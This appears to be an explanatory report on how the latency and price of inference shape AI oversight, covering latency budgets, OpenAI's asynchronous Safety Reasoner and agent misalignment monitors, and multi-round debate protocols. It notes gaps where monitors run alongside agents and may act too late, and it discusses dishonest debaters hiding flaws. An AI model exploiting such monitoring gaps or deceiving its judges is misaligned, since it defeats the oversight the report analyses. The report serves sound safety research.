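The full model also shows that an improvement can cut price much more than delay. If an operator stores the weights of Llama 3 70B in 4 bits instead of 16, the price in Erdil's calculation drops by two thirds, from 70 to 23 cents per million tokens, while the speed rises by half, from 83 to 122 tokens per second. New hardware has a similarly uneven effect. Over three generations of NVIDIA chips, from the V100 to the H100, the speed available at a given cost per token rose by only about 25 percent per generation.

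SemiAnalysis reports that memory bandwidth grows two- to threefold with each chip generation, but memory latency, the wait before any data arrive, has not improved. If bandwidth were the only limit, a server with eight of NVIDIA's B200 chips could generate more than 3,000 tokens per second for one user of the open model GLM-5. The best result with conventional serving software, on a larger and newer NVIDIA system, was 256 tokens per second. Buying more chips doesn't shrink fixed delays such as memory latency, but engineers can reduce them with specialised software or chips. Speculative decoding also spreads the delays over more text by producing several tokens per forward pass of the large model.

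### What sellers charge for speed

Posted prices confirm that speed is a separate product. In February 2026, Anthropic began offering a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6, which ran the same model at 2.5 times the speed for six times the standard price, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*. With Opus 4.8, which Axios' *Anthropic releases new model, Opus 4.8* (2026) covered on 28 May, Anthropic cut the price of fast mode to a third of its earlier level. In November, Anthropic's *Fast mode* still listed up to 2.5 times the speed, at about twice the standard price.

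| 2026 | Model | Standard price per million output tokens | Fast price | Price multiple | Speed multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Claude Opus 4.6 | $25 | $150 | 6 | 2.5 |
| May | Claude Opus 4.8 | $25 | $50 | 2 | 2.5 |
| November | Claude Opus 5.5 | $20 | $40 | 2 | up to 2.5 |

In nine months, fast tokens became almost four times cheaper, but the speed-up they offered did not grow. The table gives the speed-up relative to each model's own standard speed, so both modes may have become faster in absolute terms.

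*The State of Scaling LLM Inference (NV vs. AMD)* (2026), a technical commentary, explains fast mode as ordinary batching, with fewer users per batch on the same hardware and a higher price for each user. This is consistent with Anthropic's description of fast mode, which is only that it is a faster configuration of the same model. But batching does not explain why the surcharge fell so far while the speed-up stayed the same. The surcharge may have fallen because of better engineering or a smaller profit margin, so it is poor evidence of what speed costs to produce.

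Fast mode mainly speeds up decoding and barely shortens the time to first token. When a checker reads a 50,000-token prompt and writes a 500-token verdict, decoding 2.5 times faster cuts the call from about 7.5 to 3.7 seconds. If the verdict is a single word, nearly all the delay comes before the first token, so the developer pays twice as much for almost no gain in speed.

In July 2026, OpenAI guaranteed enterprise customers of its fast mode a minimum speed for each model. These minimums ranged from 50 to 100 tokens per second, while output prices ranged from 80 cents per million tokens for GPT-4.1 nano to $75 for GPT-5.5, a factor of more than 90. Switching to a much cheaper model therefore at most doubled the guaranteed speed. The May 2024 version of GPT-4o cost less than half as much as GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's newest frontier model, but had the same minimum of 80 tokens per second.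 These guarantees are not measured speeds, and a cautious seller will promise less than it expects to deliver.

Customers who can wait pay less. Anthropic takes 50 percent off input and output tokens for batch processing, in which a customer submits many requests and collects the results later. Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* lists a million output tokens from Opus 4.6 at $12.50 in batch processing and $150 in fast mode, a twelvefold difference that depends only on how soon the customer wants the text. The batch discount suits after-the-fact review, but a blocking check can't use it because the action being checked has to wait for the result.

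### Smaller models and shorter answers

One can object that cheaper tokens do save time indirectly. Much of the fall in prices comes from smaller models that match the performance of older, larger ones, and smaller models are faster. Newer models may also need fewer tokens for the same result.

Token prices have fallen sharply. Artificial Analysis' *State of AI* (2025) reports that the price per token for the performance of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, fell 128-fold during 2025, mainly because smaller models caught up. The firm also suggests roughly how GPT-4's level of performance had become a hundred times cheaper. Smaller and sparser models cut the computation by a factor of ten, better software cut it by a further factor of three, and new hardware cut costs by a factor of three.

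Shrinking a model lowers its price more than its delay. The arithmetic per token is proportional to the number of weights, but under Erdil's rule the top speed rises only with the square root of the reduction in size. A model a tenth of the size costs about a tenth as much to run and is about three times faster. If smaller models had been the only cause of a hundredfold fall in price, speed should have risen tenfold under the rule, close to the sevenfold gain that Hill-Smith and Cameron describe. The agreement is partly luck, because other causes contributed to the fall in price and many of the newer models use only some of their weights for each token.

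The evidence that newer models need fewer tokens is mixed. Anthropic says that Opus 4.8 at its default setting gets better results on coding tasks than its predecessor with about as many tokens, so matching the old results might take fewer. Artificial Analysis found that the September 2025 versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote fewer tokens than the versions they replaced. But Epoch AI checked six of its price trends against the full cost of running the tests. In the case with the largest difference, the price per token fell 400-fold per year while the cost of the test fell only 200-fold, which suggests that models were using about twice as many tokens each year to reach the same score.

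The switch to reasoning models outweighs these changes. In a 2025 comparison by Artificial Analysis, reasoning models wrote an average of 77 million tokens to complete a set of tests, compared with 14 million for other models. Hill-Smith and Cameron report that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 typically took 4.7 seconds to deliver a complete answer of 500 tokens, while the reasoning model o4-mini took more than 40 seconds. A developer who switched from GPT-4.1 to o4-mini for accuracy would have lost about as much time as two years of faster decoding had saved at GPT-4's level. Gundlach and colleagues found the same pattern in spending. The total cost of running a benchmark stayed level or rose because people chose larger models that reasoned for longer.

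The time saved by cheaper tokens depends on what the checker has to judge. Recognising a request for bomb-making instructions is not much harder than it was in 2023, apart from new tricks for disguising such requests, so developers can give the task to ever smaller and faster models. Judging the work of the newest agents, however, gets harder as the agents improve. A checker for these agents may need a large, recent model that reasons at length, so it benefits little from the speed of smaller models or shorter answers.

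## How long each use can wait, and how to tell delay from cost

A large checker that reasons at length can take 40 seconds to reach a verdict. That is far too slow for a phone call but would hardly matter in an audit, because the two uses have different latency budgets. A latency budget is the longest a verdict can be delayed and still be useful for a given purpose.

| Use | The wait that counts | Latency budget |
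|---|---|---|
| Spoken conversation | End of the person's turn to start of the reply | 2 seconds, 4 at most |
| Typed chat | Sending the message to seeing the first text | About 10 seconds, more with a reasoning model |
| Agent taking hundreds of steps | Start to end of the task | A few extra minutes in total, so about a second per step |
| Background research | Request to finished report | Minutes |
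| Training, evaluation and audit | Start of the review to its verdict | Hours |

The evidence for these figures is fairly good for speech and mixed for typed chat. For the other uses it is thin, and the budgets come mostly from arithmetic and from delays that customers and developers already accept.

### Spoken conversation

People leave very short gaps when they take turns speaking. *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation* (Stivers et al., 2009) compared ten languages and found that speakers of all ten avoid overlaps and silences. On average, the answer to a yes-or-no question began 208 milliseconds after the question ended, according to *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations*. The average was 7 milliseconds for Japanese and 469 for Danish. *Human turn-taking development*, a 2025 review, cites a later study of 24 languages that found an average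 gap of 59 milliseconds.

These gaps are shorter than the time a person needs to produce speech. In *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language*, Levinson and Torreira (2015) put that time at over 600 milliseconds and infer that people prepare a reply while the other person is still talking. A voice assistant that starts computing only when the speaker falls silent can hardly match human timing, even without an oversight check.

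Users tolerate longer delays from a machine. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues, 2025), people talked with nine virtual-reality characters that began to reply after 1.5, 4 or 6.5 seconds. Longer delays worsened people's impressions of the characters, and delays beyond 4 seconds were harder to tolerate. A thinking gesture with a phrase such as "Hmm, let's see" made the wait seem shorter, but a loading icon with a sound made no significant difference.

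In earlier research that Maslych and colleagues review, discomfort starts at about two seconds of delay. Their own experiment can't confirm that figure, because their system took an average of 1.5 seconds to recognise the speech, write a reply and voice it. A similar system with a two-second budget would leave half a second for a blocking check.

### Typed chat

*Response time in man-computer conversational transactions* (Miller, 1968) lists seventeen kinds of response that a person at a terminal waits for, with time limits that depend on the task. The limits include 0.1 seconds for a key press, two seconds for a routine request, five for a complex one, and 15 seconds to a minute for loading a program. Miller, a behavioural scientist at IBM, called the numbers his "best calculated guesses" and wanted researchers to test them on real tasks.

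Miller's reasoning is more useful for oversight than his numbers. He argued that people accept a delay more readily once they have finished part of a task, because they no longer have to hold that part in mind. A check on a finished draft should therefore disturb a writer less than an equally long check in the middle of a sentence. He also expected mental efficiency to fall in sudden drops as delays grow. Once a person's attention has moved elsewhere, a ten-second delay may be no better than a five-minute one. If he was right, shortening a check in a chat from 60 seconds to 30 gains little, while shortening it from 12 to 8 could gain a lot.

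The usability researcher Jakob Nielsen popularised three response-time limits of 0.1, 1 and 10 seconds. A response within 0.1 seconds feels instantaneous. *Week 4*, a set of course notes from UChicago Web Dev, quotes the other two limits as about one second for an uninterrupted flow of thought and about ten seconds for keeping attention on the exchange. On his site UX Tigers, Nielsen argues that the shortest limits stay fixed because the human brain does not change.

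A recent experiment suggests that the ten-second limit may be less strict. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, gave 240 people writing or advice tasks with GPT-4o. Each person waited 2, 9 or 20 seconds for the first token of every reply. The wait did not significantly affect how many prompts people sent. On a seven-point scale, people rated the replies less thoughtful after 2 seconds (5.76) than after 9 (6.09) or 20 (6.11), and many took the pause as a sign that the model was deliberating. Only 7 percent of those who noticed a delay described it as frustrating or disruptive.

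That is good evidence against a sudden drop-off at ten seconds, but the participants were paid and had no rival product to switch to. Each also experienced only one length of delay, so none could compare a slow assistant with a fast one. Ten seconds is still a sensible limit on delay for a product whose users can leave.

Latency budgets also change over time. Users of reasoning models now wait far longer than chat users did in 2023. A five-second check would almost double the wait for a chat reply that starts after six seconds, but would add less than 3 percent to the three-minute wait for GPT-6 Astra at its highest setting. In August 2025, Gizmodo's *OpenAI Brings Back Fan-Favorite GPT-4o After a Massive User Revolt* reported that the share of ChatGPT Plus subscribers using reasoning models on a given day had risen from 7 to 24 percent. Some of that rise may have come from OpenAI's router,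 which automatically chose a model for each question.

Many people still don't want to wait. OpenAI later withdrew the router from free users and $5 subscribers and gave them GPT-5.2 Instant by default, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*. OpenAI had also added an "Answer now" button that lets users cut the reasoning short. One product can have several latency budgets, depending on who is asking and what they expect.

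### Agents with hundreds of steps

An agent repeats a cycle: the model chooses an action, the action runs, and the model reads the result. If a blocking check precedes every action, small delays add up:

added time = checks on the critical path × time per check

A two-second check on each of 300 steps adds 600 seconds, or 10 minutes. If each step otherwise takes 7.5 seconds, like the model call in the earlier worked example, the run takes 37.5 minutes without checks and 47.5 minutes with them. A checker as slow as the agent doubles the run to 75 minutes. A developer who will accept five extra minutes can use one second for each check.

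Only checks on the critical path add delay. If the agent can divide the 300 steps into three equal branches and run them in parallel, two-second checks add 200 seconds instead of 600.

A developer can also use a cascade, which applies a fast, rough check to every step and a slow, careful one to the steps it flags. If a task has 300 steps, the fast check takes 0.2 seconds, the slow one takes 20, and the fast one flags 5 percent of steps, the total is 60 + 300 = 360 seconds, or six minutes, five of which are spent on the 15 flagged steps. If the fast check flagged 10 percent of steps, the cascade would take 11 minutes, compared with 10 minutes for a single two-second check on every step.

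How many extra minutes users will accept depends partly on whether they are watching. Someone following the agent's work notices each pause, much as in a chat, and when a coding agent asks for approval, that person's reaction time adds to the delay. If the user is doing something else, only the finishing time matters.

### Background tasks, training and audit

Someone who asks for a research report and then turns to other work isn't holding a train of thought while waiting, so the deadline sets the latency budget. Miller similarly wrote that getting an answer in fifteen minutes instead of two days might make an organisation more efficient but does not change how the person thinks. A 100-second chain of checks makes a ten-minute report take about a sixth longer, and few users would refuse that if the report became more reliable. Some OpenAI and Anthropic customers agree to wait hours in return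 for a discount.

Decisions about a whole model allow still more time. OpenAI did not let employees use GPT-6 Astra internally until it had undergone alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also describes an initial period of restricted use, and OpenAI paused work that did not yet meet the new safeguards. Nobody is waiting for a reply during such an evaluation, so slow methods fit more easily, including debate as a way of training models.

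Training can tolerate less delay than it seems, though, because delays add up over a long series of updates. In the simplest arrangement, each update needs grades for the model's latest answers. If grading delays each of 1,000 updates by one minute, training takes almost 17 hours longer.

### Two questions about a missing method

When a developer leaves a method out of a product, price and delay are easy to confuse because both grow with the number of tokens. The Decoder describes GPT-5.2 Instant as both the fastest and the cheapest model in its series, so OpenAI's choice of default does not reveal which of the two mattered more. Two hypothetical questions help to separate them:

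- Would the developer use the method if tokens were free but no faster?
- Would the developer use it if it were instant but no cheaper?

| Free but no faster | Instant but no cheaper | What kept the method out |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Price |
| No | Yes | Delay |
| Yes | Yes | The combination, since the developer would accept either one alone |
| No | No | Price and delay, each of them sufficient, or something else entirely |

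If both answers are no, it helps to ask whether the developer would use the method if it were both free and instant. If not, neither price nor delay explains why the developer doesn't use it.

The first question has to be about a service of fixed speed. Otherwise a developer with free tokens could choose a fast mode, and we could mistake a delay problem for a price problem.

Nobody can run these experiments, but developers' choices can provide similar evidence. If a developer pays to check all traffic but sends replies before the checks finish, cost is a poor explanation for not holding the replies, since the developer pays for the checks either way. Delay is a poor explanation when a developer reviews only a sample of old logs, since no user is waiting.

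The test must also rule out three other explanations: poor accuracy, false alarms and engineering effort. A method that gives unreliable verdicts may not be worth using, however cheap or fast it is. But accuracy and delay are hard to separate when the checker is a reasoning model. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, a reasoning model that classifies content, recommends lower reasoning effort for faster answers to simple cases and higher effort for complicated ones. If the fast setting is too inaccurate and the accurate one too slow, the underlying problem is delay. Both questions should therefore be about the version accurate enough to use.

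False alarms can be even harder to distinguish from delay as the reason for a design choice. If steps are independent, a check that wrongly flags one harmless action in 1,000 would interrupt about 26 percent of harmless 300-step runs at least once. A developer might move such a check into the background because a false alarm there takes up a reviewer's time but doesn't stop the user's work. To an outside observer, that decision looks the same as one made to reduce delay.

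Engineering effort can limit even a fast, affordable check. OpenAI monitors GPT-6 Astra for misaligned behaviour, but some requests from outside developers carry no lasting identifier for the conversation. The monitor can still examine each of these requests and send an alert, but even with cheaper or faster tokens it couldn't join them into one record or pause the conversation automatically.

### OpenAI's Safety Reasoner

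The Safety Reasoner is an internal OpenAI model that reasons about whether a piece of content breaks a written policy, then gives a verdict. OpenAI can change the policy without retraining the model. In October 2025, OpenAI released an open version, gpt-oss-safeguard, in two sizes.

OpenAI acknowledges in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) that the approach can take a lot of time and compute, which makes it hard to apply to all the content on a platform. It reports that safety reasoning used as much as 16 percent of total compute in some launches. OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to select the content that the Safety Reasoner examines. In some circumstances it also runs the Safety Reasoner asynchronously, so that users get quick responses while OpenAI can still intervene.

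These are separate decisions, and the test gives a different answer for each.

Price probably explains much of OpenAI's decision to examine only selected content. If tokens were free, OpenAI could review the rest afterward, when nobody is waiting. Making review instant at today's price would not help much. If, for illustration, 16 percent of compute went to reviewing a tenth of the content, reviewing all of it would raise total compute to almost two and a half times its current level, and about two thirds of the new total would go to safety reasoning. OpenAI has not published the real share. It may also see little point in carefully reviewing harmless content, such as a cake recipe.

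The decision to run the Safety Reasoner asynchronously shows the opposite pattern. If tokens were free but no faster, the decision would stay the same, because a blocking check would keep the user waiting just as long. If the check were instant but no cheaper, OpenAI would probably make it blocking, since it already pays for the verdict and a blocking check would stop harmful content before the user saw it. Delay kept the Safety Reasoner from blocking in these settings, which is also the reason OpenAI gives.

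The 16 percent figure supports this conclusion only indirectly. It is strong evidence that OpenAI is willing to devote a lot of compute to safety reasoning, but it is a maximum, and OpenAI often starts a launch with stricter policies and more compute than it uses later. OpenAI also doesn't say how much of the compute went to asynchronous checks.

Poor accuracy is a more serious rival explanation for the first decision than for the second. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that the Safety Reasoner scored 52.2 percent on an internal test, compared with 46.3 percent for the larger open model and 43.2 percent for GPT-5 in its reasoning mode. The test requires a model to apply several policies at once, and a single wrong label makes the whole answer wrong. OpenAI also says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands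 of good examples can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard. That is a reason to use a trained classifier instead, whatever the price, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI would pay for the Safety Reasoner's verdict and not wait for it.

Engineering effort is not a convincing explanation either, because OpenAI has built blocking monitors for other products. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5* describes a safety reasoning model that examines a generated image before the user sees it, and *Sora 2* describes a similar monitor that can block a finished video. Users have to wait for an image or video anyway, so a few more seconds matter less than in a chat, where text could appear at once. This fits the explanation that delay is the reason, but the comparison is imperfect because images and text need different monitors and raise different risks.

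False alarms are the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. A mistaken block is worse for the user than a mistaken background flag, and OpenAI's published scores for the Safety Reasoner do not separate false alarms from missed violations. OpenAI's stated reason for running checks in the background is to keep responses quick, but it may have had other reasons.

The size of the effect is also unclear from this case, because OpenAI has not published how many seconds the Safety Reasoner takes or how often it runs asynchronously. OpenAI still used the method in its products, but in some settings the delay led it to move the check to a point where it offers weaker protection.

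By September 2026, OpenAI was using a similar model as a blocking check on part of the text that GPT-6 Astra writes. OpenAI reports that a fast classifier scans messages in all conversations for biological, chemical and cybersecurity topics, and passes what it flags to a safety reasoner that can block the response. A separate monitor for misaligned behaviour covers nearly all of the model's work with tools, at "significant compute cost", but it runs alongside the agent, and OpenAI warns that harmful actions can occur before it intervenes. Since OpenAI already pays for this broad coverage, cost is a weak explanation for why the monitor doesn't hold actions until it has checked them. The delay this would add is a better explanation, but OpenAI doesn't give a reason, and concern about false alarms could have led to the same choice.

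OpenAI also limits who has to wait. According to its developer guide *Safety checks*, OpenAI holds back replies for additional checks as an early response to a user who may be breaking the rules. On a help page, it tells GPT-5.6 users that such checks can take extra time. Users who find the wait too long may be able to retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and less capable model that skips this additional check.

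## Debate in several rounds

OpenAI's safety reasoner reads a message and reaches its verdict alone, but the judge of a debate has to wait for two other models to finish arguing. Each speech that answers an earlier one adds another sequential step, because it cannot begin until the earlier speech is finished.

### The protocol

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions that are too hard for people to judge directly. The simplest version has five steps:

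1. Two agents receive the same question.
2. Each agent states an answer. Both may give the same one.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which agent gave the most true and useful information.
5. One agent wins and the other loses, so each learns to maximise its own chance of winning.

The rules don't force either agent to defend a falsehood. The method depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in this game. If that is true, both agents do best by telling the truth and looking for flaws the other side missed.

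"AI Safety via Debate" gives an example in which Alice and Bob debate where someone should go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped after the two answers might choose Bali, and one who stopped after Alice's objection would choose Alaska. Ending a debate early to save time can therefore change the verdict, even if the judge already feels certain.

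Bob has to wait for Alice's objection because there are too many possible objections to answer in advance. If the debaters have ten sensible options at each turn, there are 10,000 possible four-statement lines of argument, and a debate follows only one. Taking turns saves a great deal of work but adds sequential depth. The line they follow is good evidence about the rest only if both sides choose their strongest arguments.

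### How long three rounds take

Suppose two debaters give three speeches each, at 300 tokens a speech, and a model acting as judge then writes 500 tokens of reasoning and verdict. The two answers under debate already exist. The debaters and the judge all write 80 tokens per second after a 0.5-second wait for the first token.

one speech = 0.5 + 300/80 = 4.25 seconds

verdict = 0.5 + 500/80 = 6.75 seconds

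speaking in turn = 6 × 4.25 + 6.75 = 32.25 seconds

both sides writing at once = 3 × 4.25 + 6.75 = 19.5 seconds

| Rounds | In turn | Both at once | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.25 seconds | 11 seconds | 1,100 |
| 3 | 32.25 seconds | 19.5 seconds | 2,300 |
| 10 | 91.75 seconds | 49.25 seconds | 6,500 |

At GPT-6.2 Astra's standard price, writing the three-round debate costs 9.2 cents in either arrangement. Irving and colleagues suggest simultaneous turns for a different reason, to remove any advantage from speaking first or second. They warn that this may make the game noisier or harder to learn.

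The two arrangements are not equivalent, because in a simultaneous round each debater sees only the speeches from earlier rounds. When debaters take turns, three rounds produce a chain of six speeches, each of which can answer the one before, while three simultaneous rounds produce chains of only three. Debaters need six simultaneous rounds to get a chain of six, which again takes 32.25 seconds and doubles the number of speeches.

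The growing transcript adds little delay. By the end of the debate it contains 1,800 tokens, which would add about 0.02 seconds to the time to first token at the rate Epoch AI measured for GPT-5.6 Sol. Hidden reasoning would add much more. If each debater wrote 2,000 tokens of hidden reasoning before each speech, the debate would take another 150 seconds if they spoke in turn, or 75 seconds if they spoke simultaneously.

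A human judge who reads about 10 tokens per second takes three minutes to read the six speeches, and so becomes the slowest part of the debate.

### More statements, harder questions

Irving and colleagues use complexity theory to describe which questions a limited judge could settle with the help of a debate. They model the human judge as a polynomial-time algorithm H that outputs 1 if it accepts a claim. They assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly.

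| Statements | The claim about question q is true if | Class of problems |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | H(q) = 1 | P |
| 1 | some x gives H(q, x) = 1 | NP |
| 2 | some x gives H(q, x, y) = 1 for every y | Σ₂P |
| n | the same pattern continues for n statements | ΣₙP |
| Polynomially many | the pattern's length grows with the question | PSPACE |

With one statement, Alice only has to find evidence x that the judge accepts. With two, Bob may reply, so she needs an x that survives every possible reply y. Each further statement adds another "for some" or "for every", and the resulting levels together form the polynomial hierarchy. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, such as perfect play in Go with a limited number of turns.

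When debaters take turns, three rounds contain six statements, which correspond to the sixth level of the polynomial hierarchy. Most theorists believe that each level contains problems the level below does not, but nobody has proved it. Irving and colleagues call the comparison between debate and the hierarchy an analogy. It explains why more rounds could help, but doesn't predict that a third round will improve the verdict on any particular question.

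Some very large arguments need relatively few rounds. Suppose Alice claims to know how many prime numbers there are up to 2²⁰, which is about a million. She also states how many lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, she must be wrong about at least one half, and Bob picks a half that he says is wrong. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. Apart from that, the judge only has to add and subtract.

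At 20 tokens a message, each of the 40 messages takes 0.75 seconds, so those 20 rounds would still take 30 seconds before the verdict. Waiting for first tokens accounts for 20 of the 30 seconds, and faster decoding wouldn't shorten that wait.

### Fewer rounds, longer messages

Theorists have known since the 1980s that some interactive proofs can be shortened to far fewer rounds. In an Arthur-Merlin game, a verifier, Arthur, sends random challenges to a single prover with unlimited computing power, Merlin, who tries to convince Arthur that a statement is true. *Arthur-Merlin Games*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Washington, explains how to reduce any constant number of exchanges to one challenge and one reply.

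Suppose Merlin normally speaks before Arthur's challenge. To reverse the order, Arthur sends many random challenges first, and Merlin must find one message that passes most of them. With enough challenges, Arthur almost never accepts a false statement. Each reversal makes the exchange longer by a polynomial factor, which is acceptable for a fixed number of rounds. If the number of rounds grows with the problem, these factors multiply to an exponential factor. For such games, Babai and Moran proved a weaker reduction, from 2t rounds to t + 1.

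This method doesn't carry over to debate, because Arthur's challenges are random while Bob picks his replies to hurt Alice's case. A general way to compress public debates to a fixed number of statements would also put all of PSPACE in one level of the polynomial hierarchy, which few theorists expect.

Private questioning gets around this obstacle. Kol and Raz (2014), in *Competing-Provers Protocols for Circuit Evaluation*, summarise the theorem from Feige and Kilian's *Making Games Short* (1997). An efficient verifier exchanges private messages with two provers of unlimited computing power. One argues that the answer is yes and the other that it is no, and whichever is right follows the protocol honestly. The verifier can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE with one round, and exactly those in EXP, the problems that a computer can solve in exponential time, with polynomially many. *Quantum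 Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers* adds that in the one-round game the provers take one turn each, in parallel, and that little seemed to be known about games of intermediate length.

Two rival provers can do in one private round what Irving and colleagues' public debate does in polynomially many statements. With language models, a developer can easily keep messages private by leaving the opponent's messages out of the prompt. Using a human judge is harder, because Feige and Kilian's proof uses algebra on an explicit description of the computation in dispute, and no such description exists of a person's judgement about, say, whether a contract clause is fair.

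Kol and Raz also calculate how communication grows as the number of rounds falls. The dispute is about the output of a circuit with s gates and depth d, and the verifier needs to know one specially encoded value of the input. With r rounds, the parties exchange about d^(1/r) bits, times a factor that grows as a power of log s. The table below is for a depth of one million. It omits the extra factor, counts each bit as one token and uses the speeds from the three-round example.

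| Rounds | Tokens | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | about 3.5 hours |
| 2 | 1,000 | 13.5 seconds |
| 3 | 100 | 2.75 seconds |
| 6 | 10 | 3.1 seconds |

The ignored factor could be large, so these durations are not realistic, but they show why one round can be slower than three. Moving text from later rounds into a single long message does not remove the sequential steps.

### Debaters with limited computing power

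Real debaters can't search an exponential number of possibilities. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest side wins with a polynomial amount of work, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The debate is about a computation of T steps, some of which depend on human judgement. In the simplest protocols, people judge only a constant number of steps, however large T is.

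In one version, Alice states the intermediate result halfway through a computation of T steps, and Bob says which half contains an error. They repeat this on the half Bob chose until a single step remains, which takes about log₂ T rounds, or 20 for a million steps. Each honest debater does work proportional to T·log T, only a logarithmic factor more than running the computation once.

Another version needs only one round. Alice writes out the entire computation, Bob names one step that he says is wrong, and the judge checks that step. The honest debaters' work stays the same, but Alice's message now has T entries. At one token per entry, she would need about 3.5 hours to write out a million steps.

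If the record already exists, as with an agent's log, Bob only has to read it and name a line. GPT-5.6 Sol would take about 18 seconds to do this for a log of 850,000 tokens, plus the time for any reasoning it writes before naming the line.

Human judgements also vary from person to person, and handling this variation requires many rounds. If one debater could pick the outcome of every uncertain judgement, each choice might look plausible while the final result was wildly improbable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prevent this by having the debaters settle each outcome with a random number that neither side controls. The next step may depend on that outcome, so a computation with T steps needs T rounds. Even at one second per round, 1,000 steps would take almost 17 minutes. The debaters' work is proportional to K²·T·log T, where K measures how strongly small shifts in the judgements can change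 the final answer.

Doubly-efficient debate is also limited because it requires an argument that people could check in full if they had enough time. Halving a claim step by step avoids that requirement but gives a dishonest debater a way to hide a flaw. Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. She divides the possible factors into ranges and says that no range contains a factor. Both debaters know from a quick test that she is wrong, but neither can find a factor, so Bob doesn't know which range to challenge. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

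Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change Bob's task so that he no longer has to locate the flaw:

1. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into q subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each subclaim is true.
3. Alice picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low.
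4. The next round treats that subclaim in the same way, and human judgement settles the last one.

Alice gains if she correctly predicts the direction of Bob's error. If one of ten subclaims is false and nobody can tell which, Bob can give each a 90 percent chance of being true. Alice then cannot reliably gain from her hidden flaw.

The number of rounds equals d, the number of levels in the breakdown. A million steps take 20 rounds if each split is into two parts, but only 6 if each is into ten. However, the proof's upper bound on Bob's work contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per split. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. A real model may need far less work than the bound, but the bound suggests that using fewer rounds could require much more work.

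The guarantee that an honest Alice can win also depends on stability. An argument is ρ-stable if small errors of size ε in the probabilities of its subclaims change the probability of its main conclusion by at most ρ·ε. An argument based on the majority result of many drug trials is fairly stable, but a mathematical proof that fails if one lemma fails is not. A correct, honest argument loses if it is unstable. The 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem by changing the definition of stability.

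Deep debates also make training less efficient, because the difference in reward between honest and dishonest provers shrinks in proportion to 1/ρᵈ, where d is the number of levels. With ρ = 2 and ten levels, developers would need on the order of 1,000 debates to get a useful training signal. Ordinary recursive debate with four subclaims per level would need about a million. Developers can run these debates in parallel, so they add work without making any single debate longer.

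A human judge's reading time may matter more than the debaters' writing time. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many bits of a debate a judge must inspect. For a circuit with s gates, log₂ s + 3 bits are enough, which is about 23 for a million gates. The judge reads which gate Bob disputes, then checks that gate's output and two inputs. Alice still has to write down the value of every gate, so this saves time only for the judge.

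### What extra rounds bought in experiments

In the earliest experiment, which used images rather than language, Irving and colleagues showed two programs a handwritten digit, and each program named a digit, one of them falsely. The programs then took turns revealing single pixels to a classifier that could see nothing else. The classifier was 48.2 percent accurate with four random pixels and 85.2 percent accurate with four pixels from a debate. With six pixels, the figures were 59.4 and 88.9 percent. The two extra turns therefore added 3.7 points to accuracy after a debate, although the six-pixel classifier was already more accurate without debate. The order of turns made a small difference in the six-pixel game, where the honest program won 90.4 percent of the time when it moved second and 87.4 percent when it moved first.

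Later experiments used text, and their results depended heavily on what the judge could see. Two studies by Parrish and colleagues in 2022, one with a single turn and one with two, found that debate did not help people answer hard questions about a text. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) and a 2024 study by Khan and colleagues reported better results when the debaters could read a passage hidden from the judge. Debate could then beat consultancy, in which one adviser argues for an answer unopposed. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues used weaker models to judge debates on mathematics, coding and logic problems that the judges could see in full, and found small gains or none.

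Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) conclude from this history in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that some of the benefit came from finding evidence, not from better checking. If so, a debater can provide much of that benefit in one speech by quoting the right passage.

Elasky and colleagues ran their own experiment to test the value of rebuttals directly. A strong model wrote an answer to a programming problem or a logic puzzle, and the same model, acting as critic, agreed or disagreed with it. Both then spoke for two rounds, simultaneously in each, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. The researchers compared debate with consultancy and scored the judge with F1, a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms, averaged over right and wrong answers.

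| Debater and judge | Task | Change from consultancy to debate, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4, not significant |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2, not significant |

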